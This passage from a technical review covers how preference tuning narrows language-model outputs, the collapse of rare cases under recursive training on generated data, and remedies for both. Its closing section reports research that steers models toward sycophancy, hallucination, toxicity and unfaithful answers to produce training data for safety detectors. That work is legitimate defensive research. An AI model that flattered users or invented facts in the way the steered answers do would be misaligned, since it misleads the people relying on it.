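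Part of the lost variety consists of mistakes. To estimate how much, Karouzos and colleagues measured diversity again among only the correct answers on six tasks with checkable answers. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows exact formatting instructions, 83% of the drop in diversity remained. On mathematics, 57–64% remained. On MBPP, a set of short programming problems, 38% remained, so most of the loss there came from removing faulty programs. On HumanEval, another programming test, less than 10% remained, although Think's correct solutions were still much alike in structure.

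Training made Think much more reliable. It answered 93% of GSM8K problems correctly on the first attempt, compared with 56% for the base model. The RL-Zero models that kept their variety scored between 50% and 61% on GSM8K, and 49% on IFEval, where Think scored 79%. Their 93% retention of variety therefore partly reflects how little the training changed them.

Near-identical answers make repeated attempts less useful. Taking the most frequent of 16 answers raised the base model's accuracy on GSM8K by 24 percentage points but Think's by only 0.4. On HumanEval, Think beat Instruct on the first attempt, 87.7% to 81.2%, but Instruct was more likely to solve a problem at least once in 16 attempts, 98.2% to 95.7%. Similarly, according to Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), reinforcement learning with automatic checks commonly improves accuracy on one attempt but lowers the chance of at least one success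 in several attempts.

Agreement between samples can also give false reassurance. On TruthfulQA, whose questions tend to elicit popular misconceptions, choosing the most frequent answer made every model less accurate. A developer who treats agreement as a sign of correctness would trust these models most when they repeat the same mistake.

Karouzos and colleagues also made the Think models answer without writing out their reasoning. Accuracy fell by 8% to 32% on the checkable tasks, but variety did not return on most tasks, so the format of the answers had not caused the narrowing.

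These measurements provide little evidence about answers that a model gives 1% of the time. With 16 samples per prompt, even the base model would produce such an answer at least once for only about 15% of prompts.

Models other than Olmo 3 also show this narrowing. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), which Karouzos and colleagues cite, found highly similar outputs from tuned models of many families and sizes. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) cites a second benchmark, *NoveltyBench* (2025), among other works, for the same loss of diversity.

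### Narrow answers and unfamiliar inputs

A model with narrow answers can still handle unfamiliar inputs well. The main evidence comes from Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*. They tuned the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model to summarize Reddit posts, then tested it on news articles. They also tested models that others had tuned to follow instructions. They used GPT-4 to judge the answers.

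On both tasks, models tuned with RLHF beat those with supervised tuning alone, on familiar and unfamiliar inputs. But the drop in performance from Reddit posts to news was about the same for both methods. RLHF clearly reduced the drop in only one test, which used instructions with several steps that build on each other.

Kirk and colleagues measured diversity by collecting 16 summaries of each of 500 posts. RLHF greatly reduced variety in wording and meaning among summaries of the same post, and made summaries of different posts slightly more alike. A measure of logical disagreement between summaries hardly changed.

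Early tests of the instruction-following models showed no meaningful difference in diversity, perhaps because the measures suit short texts. So the large loss of variety and the clearest advantage on unfamiliar inputs come from different tasks. The summarization results show that a narrower model can still do better on new material, but not that its performance drops less when the material changes.

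Kirk and colleagues also tried to recover variety by raising the penalty coefficient β above their usual 0.05. In the ideal formula, a higher β keeps the model closer to its more varied starting point. But both quality and diversity fell, so adjusting β does not reliably control variety in real training.

#### A later test with newer models

*An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) repeated the move from Reddit posts to news with more tuning methods. The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B. The win rate is how often a judging model preferred the tuned model's summary to the reference summary, and variety measures differences in meaning.

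| Tuning data and method | Win rate on Reddit | Win rate on news | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit, supervised | 59.6% | 36.1% | 0.46 |
| Reddit, supervised then DPO | 89.9% | 58.1% | 0.24 |
| Generated news data, supervised then DPO | 95.8% | 78.5% | 0.07–0.08 |

DPO on Reddit data halved the variety of outputs but improved the news summaries by 22 points, which agrees with Kirk and colleagues. It also widened the drop in score from Reddit to news from 23.5 to 31.8 points. A developer who wants better summaries of news would choose DPO, but using the Reddit score to predict the news score would then give a larger error.

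GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that scores groups of the model's own answers against each other, fell only 3.8 points, from a 62.6% win rate on Reddit to 58.8% on news. The drop was small because GRPO gained so little on Reddit. Its win rate on news was almost the same as DPO's.

The models with the least varied outputs got the best results on news. They were tuned to prefer a larger model's summaries of news articles over the original summaries. To test whether the improvement came from the larger model's skill or from the news articles, Karouzos and colleagues also had it summarize Reddit posts. DPO on the Reddit summaries gave a win rate of 62.9% on news, compared with 78.5% for DPO on the news summaries. Using only a tenth of the news data still gave 77.1%.

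So training on the right kind of input mattered far more than keeping answers varied, which fits the distinction between coverage of situations and output diversity. It also means the best models were already familiar with news, so their narrow answers are not evidence that they would cope with a third kind of text.

The judge may also overlook some of what the models lost, because each summary reads well alone and the judge never saw them together. About 10% of the narrow models' summaries followed one template, compared with only 0.2% of the human summaries. The template begins "The article discusses" and goes on to what the author argues and recommends.

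The same study tuned models on requests about cybercrime and tested their safety on requests about violence. Supervised tuning left the models safe on only 39–42% of the violence prompts, but they were hardly safer on cybercrime, so they had little caution to transfer. KTO, a method that learns from answers labelled good or bad, made OLMo-3-7B safe on 74.5% of the cybercrime prompts and 76.5% of the violence prompts. Caution can therefore transfer between kinds of harm, though neither figure would be good enough for a real assistant.

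#### Does reinforcement learning generalize better?

A related debate is about how supervised fine-tuning (SFT) compares with reinforcement learning (RL) on tasks that have checkable answers. According to *The Two-Stage Decision-Sampling Hypothesis* (2026), a 2025 study by Chu and colleagues found that SFT made models 8–80% worse on altered versions of their tasks, while RL made them 3–61% better. This finding became known as "SFT memorizes, RL generalizes".

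Later work has weakened the claim that supervised tuning memorizes while reinforcement learning generalizes. *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* (2025) finds that reinforcement learning mainly restores abilities lost during the preceding supervised stage. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) reports that supervised tuning can match or beat reinforcement learning if the training data are suitable. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) points out that the earlier comparisons differed in training length and in whether their examples included worked reasoning.

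In *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, Li, Yi and colleagues (2026) prove that the gap between performance on training prompts and on new ones shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of training examples. The proof assumes a linear reward and training data that covers the relevant features, so the guarantee does not extend to situations whose features are missing from that data.

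### When a model can no longer give the other answer

A narrow default does little harm if the model can still answer differently when the situation requires it. An assistant that usually suggests meat dishes is fine as long as it gives a vegan user a vegan recipe. Dierking and colleagues tested whether tuning damages this ability.

The researchers used multiple-choice questions about everyday decisions that set two values against each other, such as individual freedom and loyalty to the group. They trained GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4 to favor one side, then checked what each model chose by default and whether it could follow an instruction to take the other. The tests included topics absent from the training.

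Supervised tuning led the models to choose the trained side on nearly all new questions early in the first pass through the data. At first, they could still take the other side when instructed to, but this ability declined with further training. RLHF and DPO had the same two effects, and the ability declined more when the penalty for moving away from the starting model was weaker.

The models were mostly not refusing. They also increasingly failed to identify which of two answers expressed a value that Dierking and colleagues had described to them. Some models could still argue for the other side in their own words after they had stopped choosing it in multiple-choice questions, but eventually they got worse at this too.

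The damage was largely reversible. Dierking and colleagues took Llama-3.1 models that had almost completely lost the ability and briefly trained them to recognize which answer matched which value. Both recognition and the ability to follow instructions rose from near zero to over 90% on new questions, while the models mostly kept their trained default. The recognition and instruction prompts had similar wording, so some of the recovery may come from practice on a closely related task.

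This experiment pushed models toward one side of a single question, a much narrower target than developers use when they tune a commercial assistant, but it still qualifies the reassuring results on summaries. A model can lose the ability to act on an unusual instruction and still look reliable on ordinary prompts, and tests of its default answers would not reveal the loss.

### Some models are too varied

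Less variety is an error only relative to some target. Skobelev and colleagues (September 2026) measure how often two independent answers to the same question match, then divide the model's rate by the human rate. A ratio of 2 means the model has half as many effective choices as people do, and a ratio below 1 means it is too varied.

The researchers tested four small instruction-tuned models on three large opinion surveys. Three of the models were too narrow, with typical ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, and the fourth was close to 1. On programming problems, two models were too narrow and two were too varied, with ratios from 0.74 to 1.64. The human programs were all correct, while the models' programs only had to be valid Python, so some of the extra variety may be errors.

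Supervised tuning on human answers corrected both errors. After about 3,000 survey examples, every model's typical ratio was within 10% of the human level on every survey. Tuning on fewer examples could make the ratio worse. For the model that started near 1, it rose to 2.22 on one survey before recovering.

Skobelev and colleagues' result is consistent with the losses of variety in Olmo 3's supervised stages. Supervised tuning reproduces the variety of its examples if there are enough of them, but Olmo 3's examples came from two other models, which supply less variety than thousands of survey respondents. Skobelev and colleagues did not test preference tuning, where even the ideal result is narrower than people's preferences, however much data is used.

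Rare answers hardly affect the matching rate or other diversity scores. The matching rate is the sum of every answer's squared share, so an answer with a 1% share adds only 0.0001.

### Ways to keep more answers

The most direct remedy changes the penalty. The KL divergence combines two things: how unlikely the tuned model's answers are under the starting model, and how varied they are. Slocum and colleagues give each its own coefficient, keeping β for the first and using α for the second. With two answers, the ideal share of an answer that a fraction m of people prefer becomes

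share ∝ p(y)^(β/α) × m^(1/α)

Setting α equal to β gives ordinary preference tuning. If 20% of people prefer an answer and β = 0.1, doubling α from 0.1 to 0.2 raises that answer's share of the model's outputs from one in a million to one in a thousand. At α = 1, each preference counts in proportion to the number of people who hold it.

A larger α also flattens the starting model's distribution. At α = 2β, two equally preferred answers that started at 99% and 1% end up at about 91% and 9%. This raises the probability of good rare answers, but also of rare nonsense unless its reward is low enough to suppress it. Slocum and colleagues found that quality falls when α is too high, and they recommend a value between the ordinary setting and 1.

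In one test, models wrote two-sentence stories about a doctor and a relative. The model tuned with ordinary DPO kept reusing the same doctor's name. Raising the sampling temperature, which makes each word choice more random, made the stories more varied but also produced strings of non-words. Tuning with α = 2β increased variety by a similar amount with much less damage. The method also improved accuracy on difficult mathematics problems when the model could make several attempts.

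GX-Chen and colleagues instead raise the reward for good answers that the starting model seldom gives, by just enough to make all good answers equally likely if training reaches its optimum. For the two correct methods with shares of 9% and 1%, the rarer one needs a bonus of β × log 9, or 0.22 at β = 0.1. They report more variety without a loss of quality for language models and for a model that designs molecules. The method depends on an accurate reward, since a bad answer wrongly scored as good gets the same boost.

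Sinha and colleagues divide each answer's reward by how often it appears in the current group of samples. In theory, this makes each answer's share of the outputs proportional to its reward. On a small grid with four equally good destinations, ordinary GRPO almost always went to one. The corrected version reached all four and cut the distance from the ideal distribution by a factor of nine. On a larger grid with 16 good destinations, it cut that distance by only 29%. The correction can't boost an answer that never appears in a group, so preserving rare answers requires large groups.

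A developer who knows which views or approaches to preserve can set their shares directly. Dierking and colleagues propose adding a penalty when the mix of views in a model's answers differs from a chosen target. Ideally, the penalty changes how often each view appears without changing the preferred ways of expressing it. In two early tests, the method moved the mix of views on one value closer to its target while the model still learned to favor one side of another value. The method cannot protect views that are missing from the target.

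A simpler option is to draw supervised examples from several differently trained models. Karouzos and colleagues recommend this based on the variety that Olmo 3's Instruct route regained. Both full routes still ended with similarly narrow answers, so broader examples may only delay the loss of variety if the later training stages stay the same.

Users can also ask for variety in the prompt. *Verbalized Sampling* (2025), which Skobelev and colleagues cite on annotators' taste for familiar answers, proposes asking a model for several answers together with their probabilities. For example, asking for five jokes with their probabilities tends to produce more variety than asking for a single joke, which tends to produce the most typical one. This needs no retraining, so it works with models whose weights the user cannot change. The stated probabilities are only the model's estimates, so a user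 who needs a 1% case at its true frequency has to check them against real data.

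## What repeated training on generated data does to rare cases

A single round of steering usually makes a rare case scarce but doesn't eliminate it. The loss can become permanent when developers train the next model on the steered model's outputs. In each round, a model generates examples, people or a program select some of them, and a new model learns from the selection and generates the next batch. Some developers do this on purpose, by training a model on its predecessor's best answers. Others do it by accident, because they collect training data from the web, which already contains many generated texts and pictures.

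### Chance loss and selection loss

Suppose a model produces a rare case 0.1% of the time, and its successor trains on 1,000 of its outputs, picked at random. The probability that none of them shows the case is 0.999^1,000, or about 37%. If none does, the successor has no examples of the case to learn from, and neither does any later model trained the same way. The case can return only if someone adds data from outside this chain of models, or if a model happens to produce it by combining other things it has learned.

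Chance leaves a rare case's share the same on average, because samples with two or three examples offset those with none. But a share that reaches zero stays there, so the losses add up over the rounds. The table shows how often a 0.1% case disappears if each model exactly reproduces the shares in its training data.

| Outputs used per round | Expected examples at the start | Lost after 1 round | Lost after 10 rounds | Lost after 100 rounds |
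|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 37% | 84% | 98% |
| 10,000 | 10 | under 0.01% | 18% | 82% |
| 100,000 | 100 | almost never | under 1 in 10 million | 14% |

Using ten times as much data delays the loss by about ten times as many rounds.

Selection loss happens however large the dataset is. Suppose a case makes up 1% of the data and steering halves its odds in each round. After ten rounds, its odds fall from 1:99 to about 1:101,000, which is a share of 0.001%. The threshold filter in the earlier example cut a rare case's odds by more than half in one pass, so halving is not an extreme assumption.

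More data helps much less here. With 10,000 outputs per round, the expected number of examples falls below one after seven rounds. With a million, this happens after 14 rounds, so a hundredfold increase delays it by only seven. After that, chance usually removes the few examples that remain.

Selection can also make a rare case more common. If steering doubles its odds each round, a case that starts at 1% of outputs makes up 91% of them after ten rounds, and the cases that used to be common are now at risk of disappearing.

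### The founding experiments

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) defines model collapse as a degenerative process in which generated data pollute the next model's training set. In early collapse, a model loses information about the tails of the distribution, where the rare cases are. In late collapse, its outputs have little variety and hardly resemble the original data.

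They prove that chance alone is enough to cause both stages. If each model reproduces the proportions in a finite sample of the previous model's outputs, eventually only one kind of output remains. The probability that a given kind is the one that remains equals its original share, so a case that starts at 1% of outputs has a 99% chance of disappearing. Real models also introduce errors because a network may be unable to represent the distribution and because training is imperfect.

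In their main experiment, they fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small language model, on a collection of Wikipedia articles. They had it write a continuation for every 64-token block of the articles, then fine-tuned the next model on those continuations. They measured perplexity on real articles, which is higher when a model predicts text less well. The first model's perplexity was 34. When later models trained only on generated text, perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points. When each round also included a random 10% of the original articles, the harm was minor.

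Later models wrote more text to which the first model assigned high probability, along with some that it would never have produced. Shumailov and colleagues generated the text by beam search, which selects for highly probable continuations, so chance was not the only cause. The experiment does not separate the effect of this selection from those of chance and imperfect training.

Alemohammad and colleagues (2023) varied the sampling bias in *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD* (MAD stands for model autophagy disorder, their name for the problem). Sampling bias is how strongly sampling is skewed toward high-quality outputs when a model generates the next training set, and strong guidance is one source of it. A stronger bias kept individual pictures good for longer but made variety disappear faster.

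They also compared three kinds of loop: training each model only on generated data, adding the same set of real data every round, and adding new real data every round. According to *Stabilizing Self-Consuming Diffusion Models with Latent Space Filtering* (2025), only new real data consistently limited the damage. For language models, even new real data may not be enough. *Large Language Models Suffer From Their Own Output* (2023) tracked how much generated texts differed from one another over as many as 50 rounds, and found that new real data slowed the loss of variety but did not stop it.

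### Where repeated selection ends up

Many image generators offer four pictures for each prompt, and the user keeps one. Some of these chosen pictures end up in public datasets. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) analyzes what happens if new models keep training on them.

They assume that a user picks each of K candidates with a probability proportional to exp(reward). When K is very large, one round of selection and retraining gives

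new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward)

After t rounds the weight is exp(t × reward), the same weight that ideal preference tuning would give with a penalty coefficient β = 1/t. Halving a case's odds each round corresponds to lowering its reward by 0.69. Ten such rounds have the same effect as preference tuning at β = 0.1, a common setting, even though no one trains a reward model or runs reinforcement learning.

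Selection is weaker with fewer candidates, because choosing among K candidates can increase an output's probability at most K-fold in one round. If the user chooses among four pictures and the rare case has the same lower reward, its odds fall to about 57% of their previous value each round instead of 50%. After ten rounds, a case that started at 1% has a share of about 0.004%.

Ferbach and colleagues prove that the loop converges to the highest-reward part of the starting distribution. Outputs that tie for the highest reward keep their original proportions, and everything else disappears. A rare case therefore remains indefinitely only if people like it exactly as much as the best alternative.

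Selecting pictures by a reward can change how common a category is, even when the reward isn't based on category. In one test on CIFAR-10, Ferbach and colleagues selected the pictures that a classifier was most confident about, whatever their class. The class shares became more and more unequal because the classifier was more confident about some classes than others. When they mixed in two real pictures for each generated one in every round, the classes stayed roughly equal, and the average reward still rose before leveling off.

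Including real pictures in every training set limits how rare a case can become. If a fraction f of each set is real, a case's share of the set is at least f times its share among real pictures, even if selection removes every generated example. With half real data, a 1% case cannot fall below 0.5%. If selection halves the case's odds among the generated pictures each round, its share settles at about 0.67% with half real data and about 0.18% with 10% real data.

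This floor applies to the training set, and a model that learns imperfectly can still fall below it. Ferbach and colleagues also prove a limit on how far the whole distribution can move from the real one. But with four candidates per choice, their proof requires generated data to make up less than a quarter of the training set.

Their analysis keeps people's preferences fixed, while *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* lets them change in response to what the model produces. This adds the risk that preferences themselves drift. The paper proposes an algorithm that influences where the training loop settles by choosing the reference data and its share of the mix.

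### Keeping the real data

The main reply to the early warnings is that developers rarely throw away their old data. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) compared two training loops, one that replaced the training set with newly generated data each round and one that kept the original data and added each new batch to it.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues tested small language models on simple children's stories. When newly generated stories replaced the earlier data each round, error on held-out stories kept rising, and it rose faster when the models chose likely words more often. When the new stories were added to the earlier data instead, error stayed level or fell. Adding stories also gives later models more data, so the researchers ran a version of replacement in which each fully generated set was as large as the accumulated one. Error still rose,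 though more slowly, so the extra data explained only part of the benefit. A diffusion model of drug-like molecules showed the same difference between replacing and accumulating data over eight rounds.

A simple model of linear regression explains the difference. With replacement, every round adds the same amount of error, so the total grows without limit. With accumulation, the error added in round i shrinks in proportion to 1/i², because each new batch is a smaller part of the pool. The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds about 1.64, so the total error stays bounded. If each generated set replaces all earlier data but the sets grow in size, the added error shrinks only as 1/i, and the total still grows without limit.

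*Towards Theoretical Understandings of Self-Consuming Generative Models* (2024) analyzes a simplified diffusion model trained with no real data after the first round. Limiting the error requires datasets that grow with the fourth power of the round number, so the tenth dataset would have to be 10,000 times as large as the first.

#### Different meanings of collapse

The two sides disagree partly because they measure different things. Shumailov and colleagues say collapse begins when a model loses the tails of the real distribution. Alemohammad and colleagues define collapse as a growing distance from that distribution. Gerstgrasser and colleagues define it as error that keeps getting notably worse, so by their definition a training loop avoids collapse if its error stays bounded.

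A bounded error can still be higher than the first model's error. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) cites a finding by Kazdan and colleagues that accumulating generated data leaves the final model worse than one trained only on real data.

A model can also lose rare cases while its average error stays stable. If it lowers the probability of a case from 1% to 0.1% and raises the probability of everything else slightly, its average loss increases by only 0.014 nats per example. Averaged over a 200-word story, that is less than 0.0001 nats per word, too little to notice in a graph of test error.

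Gerstgrasser and colleagues' images suggest that such losses happen. They trained a series of variational autoencoders, an older type of image generator, on celebrity faces. When generated images replaced the earlier data, the faces eventually all looked alike. When generated images accumulated alongside the earlier data, error rose much more slowly and the models still produced both men and women, but they no longer seemed to produce details such as glasses and accessories. This impression comes from looking at samples rather than counting how often those details appeared. It is still the paper's most relevant evidence on rare cases, and it comes from accumulation, which is supposed to be safe.

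The language test provides little evidence about rare cases, because its "real" data were stories that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written in simple vocabulary. Much of the variety in human writing was missing before the repeated training began.

### When selection defeats accumulation

Keeping old data slows the loss of rare cases but does not stop it. Suppose a developer starts with one batch of real data, in which a case has a 1% share, and adds an equally large generated batch each round. If selection makes the case half as common in each new batch as in the current pool, its share of the pool falls to 0.34% after ten rounds and 0.11% after 100. If each new batch replaced the old data instead, the share would fall to 0.001% after ten rounds. The decline continues when old data are kept because the original data make up a shrinking part of the pool. Keeping real data at a fixed fraction of the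 pool would stop the decline.

*When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (Qiao, Du and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result for data that follow a bell curve. Without selection, accumulation preserves nearly all the variety. With 200 new samples per round, the expected variance levels off at about 99% of its original value. If each round keeps only the samples closest to a fixed target, the variance shrinks to zero even though every old batch stays in the pool. The decline follows a power law in the number of rounds, fast at first and then slow.

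A hospital or bank that checks generated data against its own records may filter out rare cases. Suppose a hospital has never treated a certain disease. Generated cases of the disease match its records poorly, so its filter discards them just as it discards malformed data, even though they are the examples the hospital most needs.

Qiao and colleagues repeatedly trained diffusion models on generated pictures. They first trained a generator on a full set of real pictures, then divided those pictures unevenly among ten parties to serve as references. In each round, they generated four times as many pictures as they needed, kept a quarter, added these to a pool, and trained the next model on a random part of the pool. When the reference contained only airplanes, airplanes quickly came to dominate the CIFAR-10 training set.

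The table shows recall, a measure of variety, after ten rounds with uneven references. STL-10 is another collection of everyday objects and animals.

| How pictures were selected | CIFAR-10 | STL-10 | Celebrity faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.28 |
| Closest to the centers of clusters in the generated set | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.48 |
| Closest to the average of the reference | 0.35 | 0.58 | 0.46 |
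| Best match to the reference's pattern of variation | 0.47 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| Scored against all ten references | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

All three ordinary rules preserved less variety than random selection on CIFAR-10, but much more on faces. Qiao and colleagues suggest that faces are so alike in structure that filtering with even a biased reference removes bad pictures without removing whole types. So an incomplete reference is most dangerous when the data contain distinct kinds, as data on rare emergencies do. But the cluster rule does not depend on a reference, so its low recall on CIFAR-10 must have another cause.

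The last row shows the proposed remedy, in which the parties exchange artificial stand-ins for their data instead of the actual records. The method favors generated examples that are useful to several parties, and it beat random selection on all three datasets. It cannot protect a case that no party has seen, and a majority of biased parties could impose their bias on the rest.

These experiments are harsher than the loop that Gerstgrasser and colleagues recommend, because the pool never included the original training pictures. The theory does include them, but it assumes one target and one bell curve.

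Selecting for variety can also slow the loss. Shi, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at Model Collapse*, argue that variance usually shrinks too slowly to matter in practice, and that a different failure happens first. Over successive rounds, their diffusion models stopped making new pictures and began to copy their training pictures. The generated pictures formed many tight clusters that together covered much the same range as before. A rare case could survive as a few pictures that each new model repeats, which might be enough examples by count but would give a detector little to learn from. Selecting training pictures that were far apart from one another slowed the change to copying.

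Accumulating data also does not automatically protect earlier steps in a pipeline. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) studies systems that first choose which measurements to use and then train a model on them. If an earlier model supplies the labels, its errors can make an important measurement look irrelevant. Once the system drops that measurement, later training on the remaining ones cannot recover the information. More data makes the ranking of measurements more precise but cannot correct a ranking that label errors have reversed.

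### Forecasting the loss of a rare case

*Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration* (Zhang, Du and Luhan, 2026) presents a method for estimating the risk of losing rare cases before repeated training begins. It also shows that counting the members of a rare category can miss the loss of its typical members.

Zhang, Du and Luhan trained image generators on T-shirts and bags from Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing pictures. Each training set had 128 pictures, some real and the rest generated by the previous model. A classifier identified the bags, and the core of the category consisted of those it scored at least as high as the median real bag. In some runs, they added noise to the generated pictures' internal codes before training the next model on them.

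In one noisy run, bags made up 20% of the real data, and 72 of the 128 training pictures were real. After six rounds, the classifier still labeled more than a fifth of the outputs as bags, but the core of the bag class had shrunk to 57% of its proper share, compared with 82% without noise. The noise turned some T-shirts into images the classifier labeled as bags and made real-looking bags less typical.

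The forecast has two parts. The first is exact arithmetic. Given the current model's shares, probability theory says how likely the next training set is to contain zero, one, two or more examples of the rare case. The second part measures how the generator responds. For a given number of rare examples, the researchers train many models for one round and record how often each produces the case. Combining the two parts gives a table P of the chances of moving from one count to another, and the risk after six rounds is

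risk = μ × P × P × P × P × P × P × h

Here μ lists the probabilities of the possible starting counts, and h lists the probability that a model trained on each count fails. A model fails if the core has less than half its proper share. Despite the paper's title, the method also needs a few short multi-round loops to supply realistic training sets for the one-round tests.

| Noise | Real pictures out of 128 | Observed failures | Forecast | Forecast if models copied shares exactly |
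|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 42.2% | 35.0% | 21.7% |
| None | 72 | 8.9% | 10.9% | 3.7% |
| Added | 72 | 35.4% | 34.6% | 21.0% |
| Added | 112 | 7.8% | 10.3% | 4.7% |

The last column matters beyond this method. In the two rows without noise, a model that copied shares exactly would lose the core only by chance. Chance accounts for at most about half of the observed failures, and the rest come from how the generator learns. The table of chance losses near the start of this section therefore underestimates the losses in real models, at least for training sets this small.

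Zhang, Du and Luhan also tested rarer bags, with shares from 1.25% to 12.5% and no added noise. The forecast risk of failure differed from the observed risk by 3.4 percentage points on average, and the limited number of test runs could explain most of that difference. The observed risk was above 20% in 15 of the 16 settings.

On simple two-dimensional data, the average error was between 2.6 and 5.7 points for nine of ten generator types. The tenth, a standard version of the DDIM diffusion sampler, had an error of 16.4 points. It produced more outliers in every round, and one-round tests cannot detect a problem that builds up this way. A forecast is also valid only for the conditions under which its tests were run. When the researchers used responses measured without noise to predict a noisy loop, they forecast a risk of 8.8%, but the actual risk was 35.4%.

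The method requires a developer to name the rare case and to have a classifier that recognizes its typical members. Nobody has yet shown that it works for training sets of millions of examples, where chance has much less effect.

### Using a model's own outputs as a bad example

In *Self-Improving Diffusion Models with Synthetic Data*, Alemohammad, Humayun and colleagues use generated data to identify a model's errors, whereas all these loops treat it as something to imitate. They train a diffusion model on real pictures, then fine-tune a copy of it on a large set of pictures the model generated. The copy exaggerates the original's errors. During sampling, the copy serves as the weaker model in the guidance method described earlier. With strength ω, this ideally multiplies each output's probability by [p(original)/p(copy)]^ω.

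Suppose a case has a share of 1% in reality and 0.7% in the original model's output, and the copy loses the same fraction again, which leaves 0.49%. At ω = 1, the corrected share is 0.7% × 0.7/0.49, or 1%. The correction recovers the real share because the copy loses the same fraction as the original did. If the copy happened to produce the case more often than the original, the same formula would make the case rarer. If the original never produces the case, no value of ω can bring it back.

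On ImageNet pictures, the original model had an FID of 2.56 (lower is better). Fine-tuning it on its own pictures worsened this to 6.07, while using the same pictures as a negative example improved it to 1.73. Alemohammad and colleagues also repeated the procedure for 100 rounds, with real data in each, and found that at some strengths, quality never fell below the first model's. Earlier methods that relied on a fixed set of real data had only limited the damage.

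FID compares averages and overall patterns of variation, so it would barely change if a 1% case disappeared. The method can also move a model's outputs toward a mix the developer chooses, which may help more with a rare case that the developer can identify and the model still produces.

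## Generated data for training safety detectors and refusals

A safety detector is a classifier that reads a model's answers and flags the bad ones, such as insults or invented facts. It has to learn from both good and bad answers, but safety training has made bad answers scarce. To get more of them, developers can prompt a model to misbehave or steer it toward bad behavior, then train the detector on the results. Steering makes a rare case common, but the generated examples may show it in only a few forms.

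### Adding a direction to a model's internal state

A language model processes text in layers. After each layer it has a long list of numbers for every token, called the hidden state. Activation steering changes the hidden state h while the model writes:

new h = h + λ × v

Here v is a direction that represents a concept, such as toxicity, and λ is the steering strength. A simple way to find v is to run the model on pairs of examples, one bad and one good, and average the differences between their hidden states.

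Deshpande, Giyahchi and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation*, tested whether answers steered this way make good training data for detectors. They studied four kinds of bad answer:

- Unfaithfulness: claims that the supplied document does not support.
- Hallucination: invented facts.
- Sycophancy: agreeing with the user at the expense of accuracy.
- Toxicity: abusive language.

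For each concept, they found v from 128 pairs in four ways: the average difference, the same difference rescaled to length 1, logistic regression, and a more flexible method called a recursive feature machine. They steered the 7- and 32-billion-parameter versions of the open model OLMo 2 at ten strengths from 0.1 to 1.

Stronger steering generally raised success, a judging model's rating of how clearly an answer shows the concept, but it also lowered coherence. Deshpande and colleagues measured variety across a set of answers by how far a compression program could shrink the set, since repetitive text shrinks more. Variety fell as strength rose in seven of the eight combinations of concept and model size, with correlations as strong as −0.93. The exception was sycophancy in the smaller model. Variety of wording within single answers fell less, so a developer who reads the answers one at a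 time could miss the loss of variety across the set, as with preference-tuned summaries.

The smaller model gave a significantly better balance of success, coherence and diversity in 8 of 16 comparisons, and the larger model did so in 2. Deshpande and colleagues therefore used only the smaller model to generate training data for detectors.

### How well the detectors worked

For each concept, Deshpande and colleagues kept the good answers in an existing dataset and replaced all the bad ones with generated answers. They then fine-tuned Mistral-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, as a detector and tested it on real, unsteered answers. The detection score, AUROC, is the chance that the detector rates a random bad answer as more suspicious than a random good one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. They used four methods at seven strengths each, for 28 settings per concept.

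| Concept | Original bad answers | Prompted bad answers | Best steered setting | Steered settings that beat prompting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | 0.998 | 0.989 | 0.991 | 2 of 28 |
| Sycophancy | 0.944 | 0.739 | 0.781 | 8 of 28 |
| Unfaithfulness | 0.768 | 0.620 | 0.697 | 19 of 28 |
| Toxicity | 0.926 | 0.836 | 0.814 | 0 of 28 |

The original examples gave the best detector every time. The best steered setting beat prompting on three of the four concepts. It closed about half of the gap between prompted and original examples for unfaithfulness and a fifth of it for sycophancy, but gained only 0.002 for hallucination. These settings are the ones that scored highest on the test data. If a developer instead chose the setting with the highest validation score, steering would beat prompting only for sycophancy and unfaithfulness.

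Most settings were worse than prompting. Deshpande and colleagues also tried 24 settings that steered a single layer toward unfaithfulness, and they count 12 of these as better than prompting (their table of AUROC scores shows 11). By their count, 41 of all 136 settings beat prompting. Steering all layers was more dependable for unfaithfulness, since all seven strengths of the same rescaled direction beat prompting.

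Too much steering can make the generated data less useful for training detectors. With the rescaled direction, the unfaithfulness detector's score rose from 0.679 at λ = 0.4 to 0.697 at λ = 0.7, then fell to 0.643 at λ = 1. With the plain average difference, the hallucination detector's score fell from 0.988 at λ = 0.4 to 0.653 at λ = 0.7.

### Choosing the steering strength

Increasing the steering strength until the answers clearly show the bad behavior would usually have been a mistake here. Across the 28 settings, success had a correlation of −0.41 with the detector's score for sycophancy and −0.57 for unfaithfulness. Fan and colleagues found much the same with pictures, where strong guidance made the classes easiest to recognize but produced the worst classifier.

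Deshpande and colleagues recommend tuning for the harmonic mean of success, coherence and diversity, after putting each on a scale from 0 to 1:

score = 3 / (1/success + 1/coherence + 1/diversity)

One low value pulls this score down sharply. With success and coherence at 0.9 and diversity at 0.1, the harmonic mean is 0.25, while the ordinary average is 0.63.

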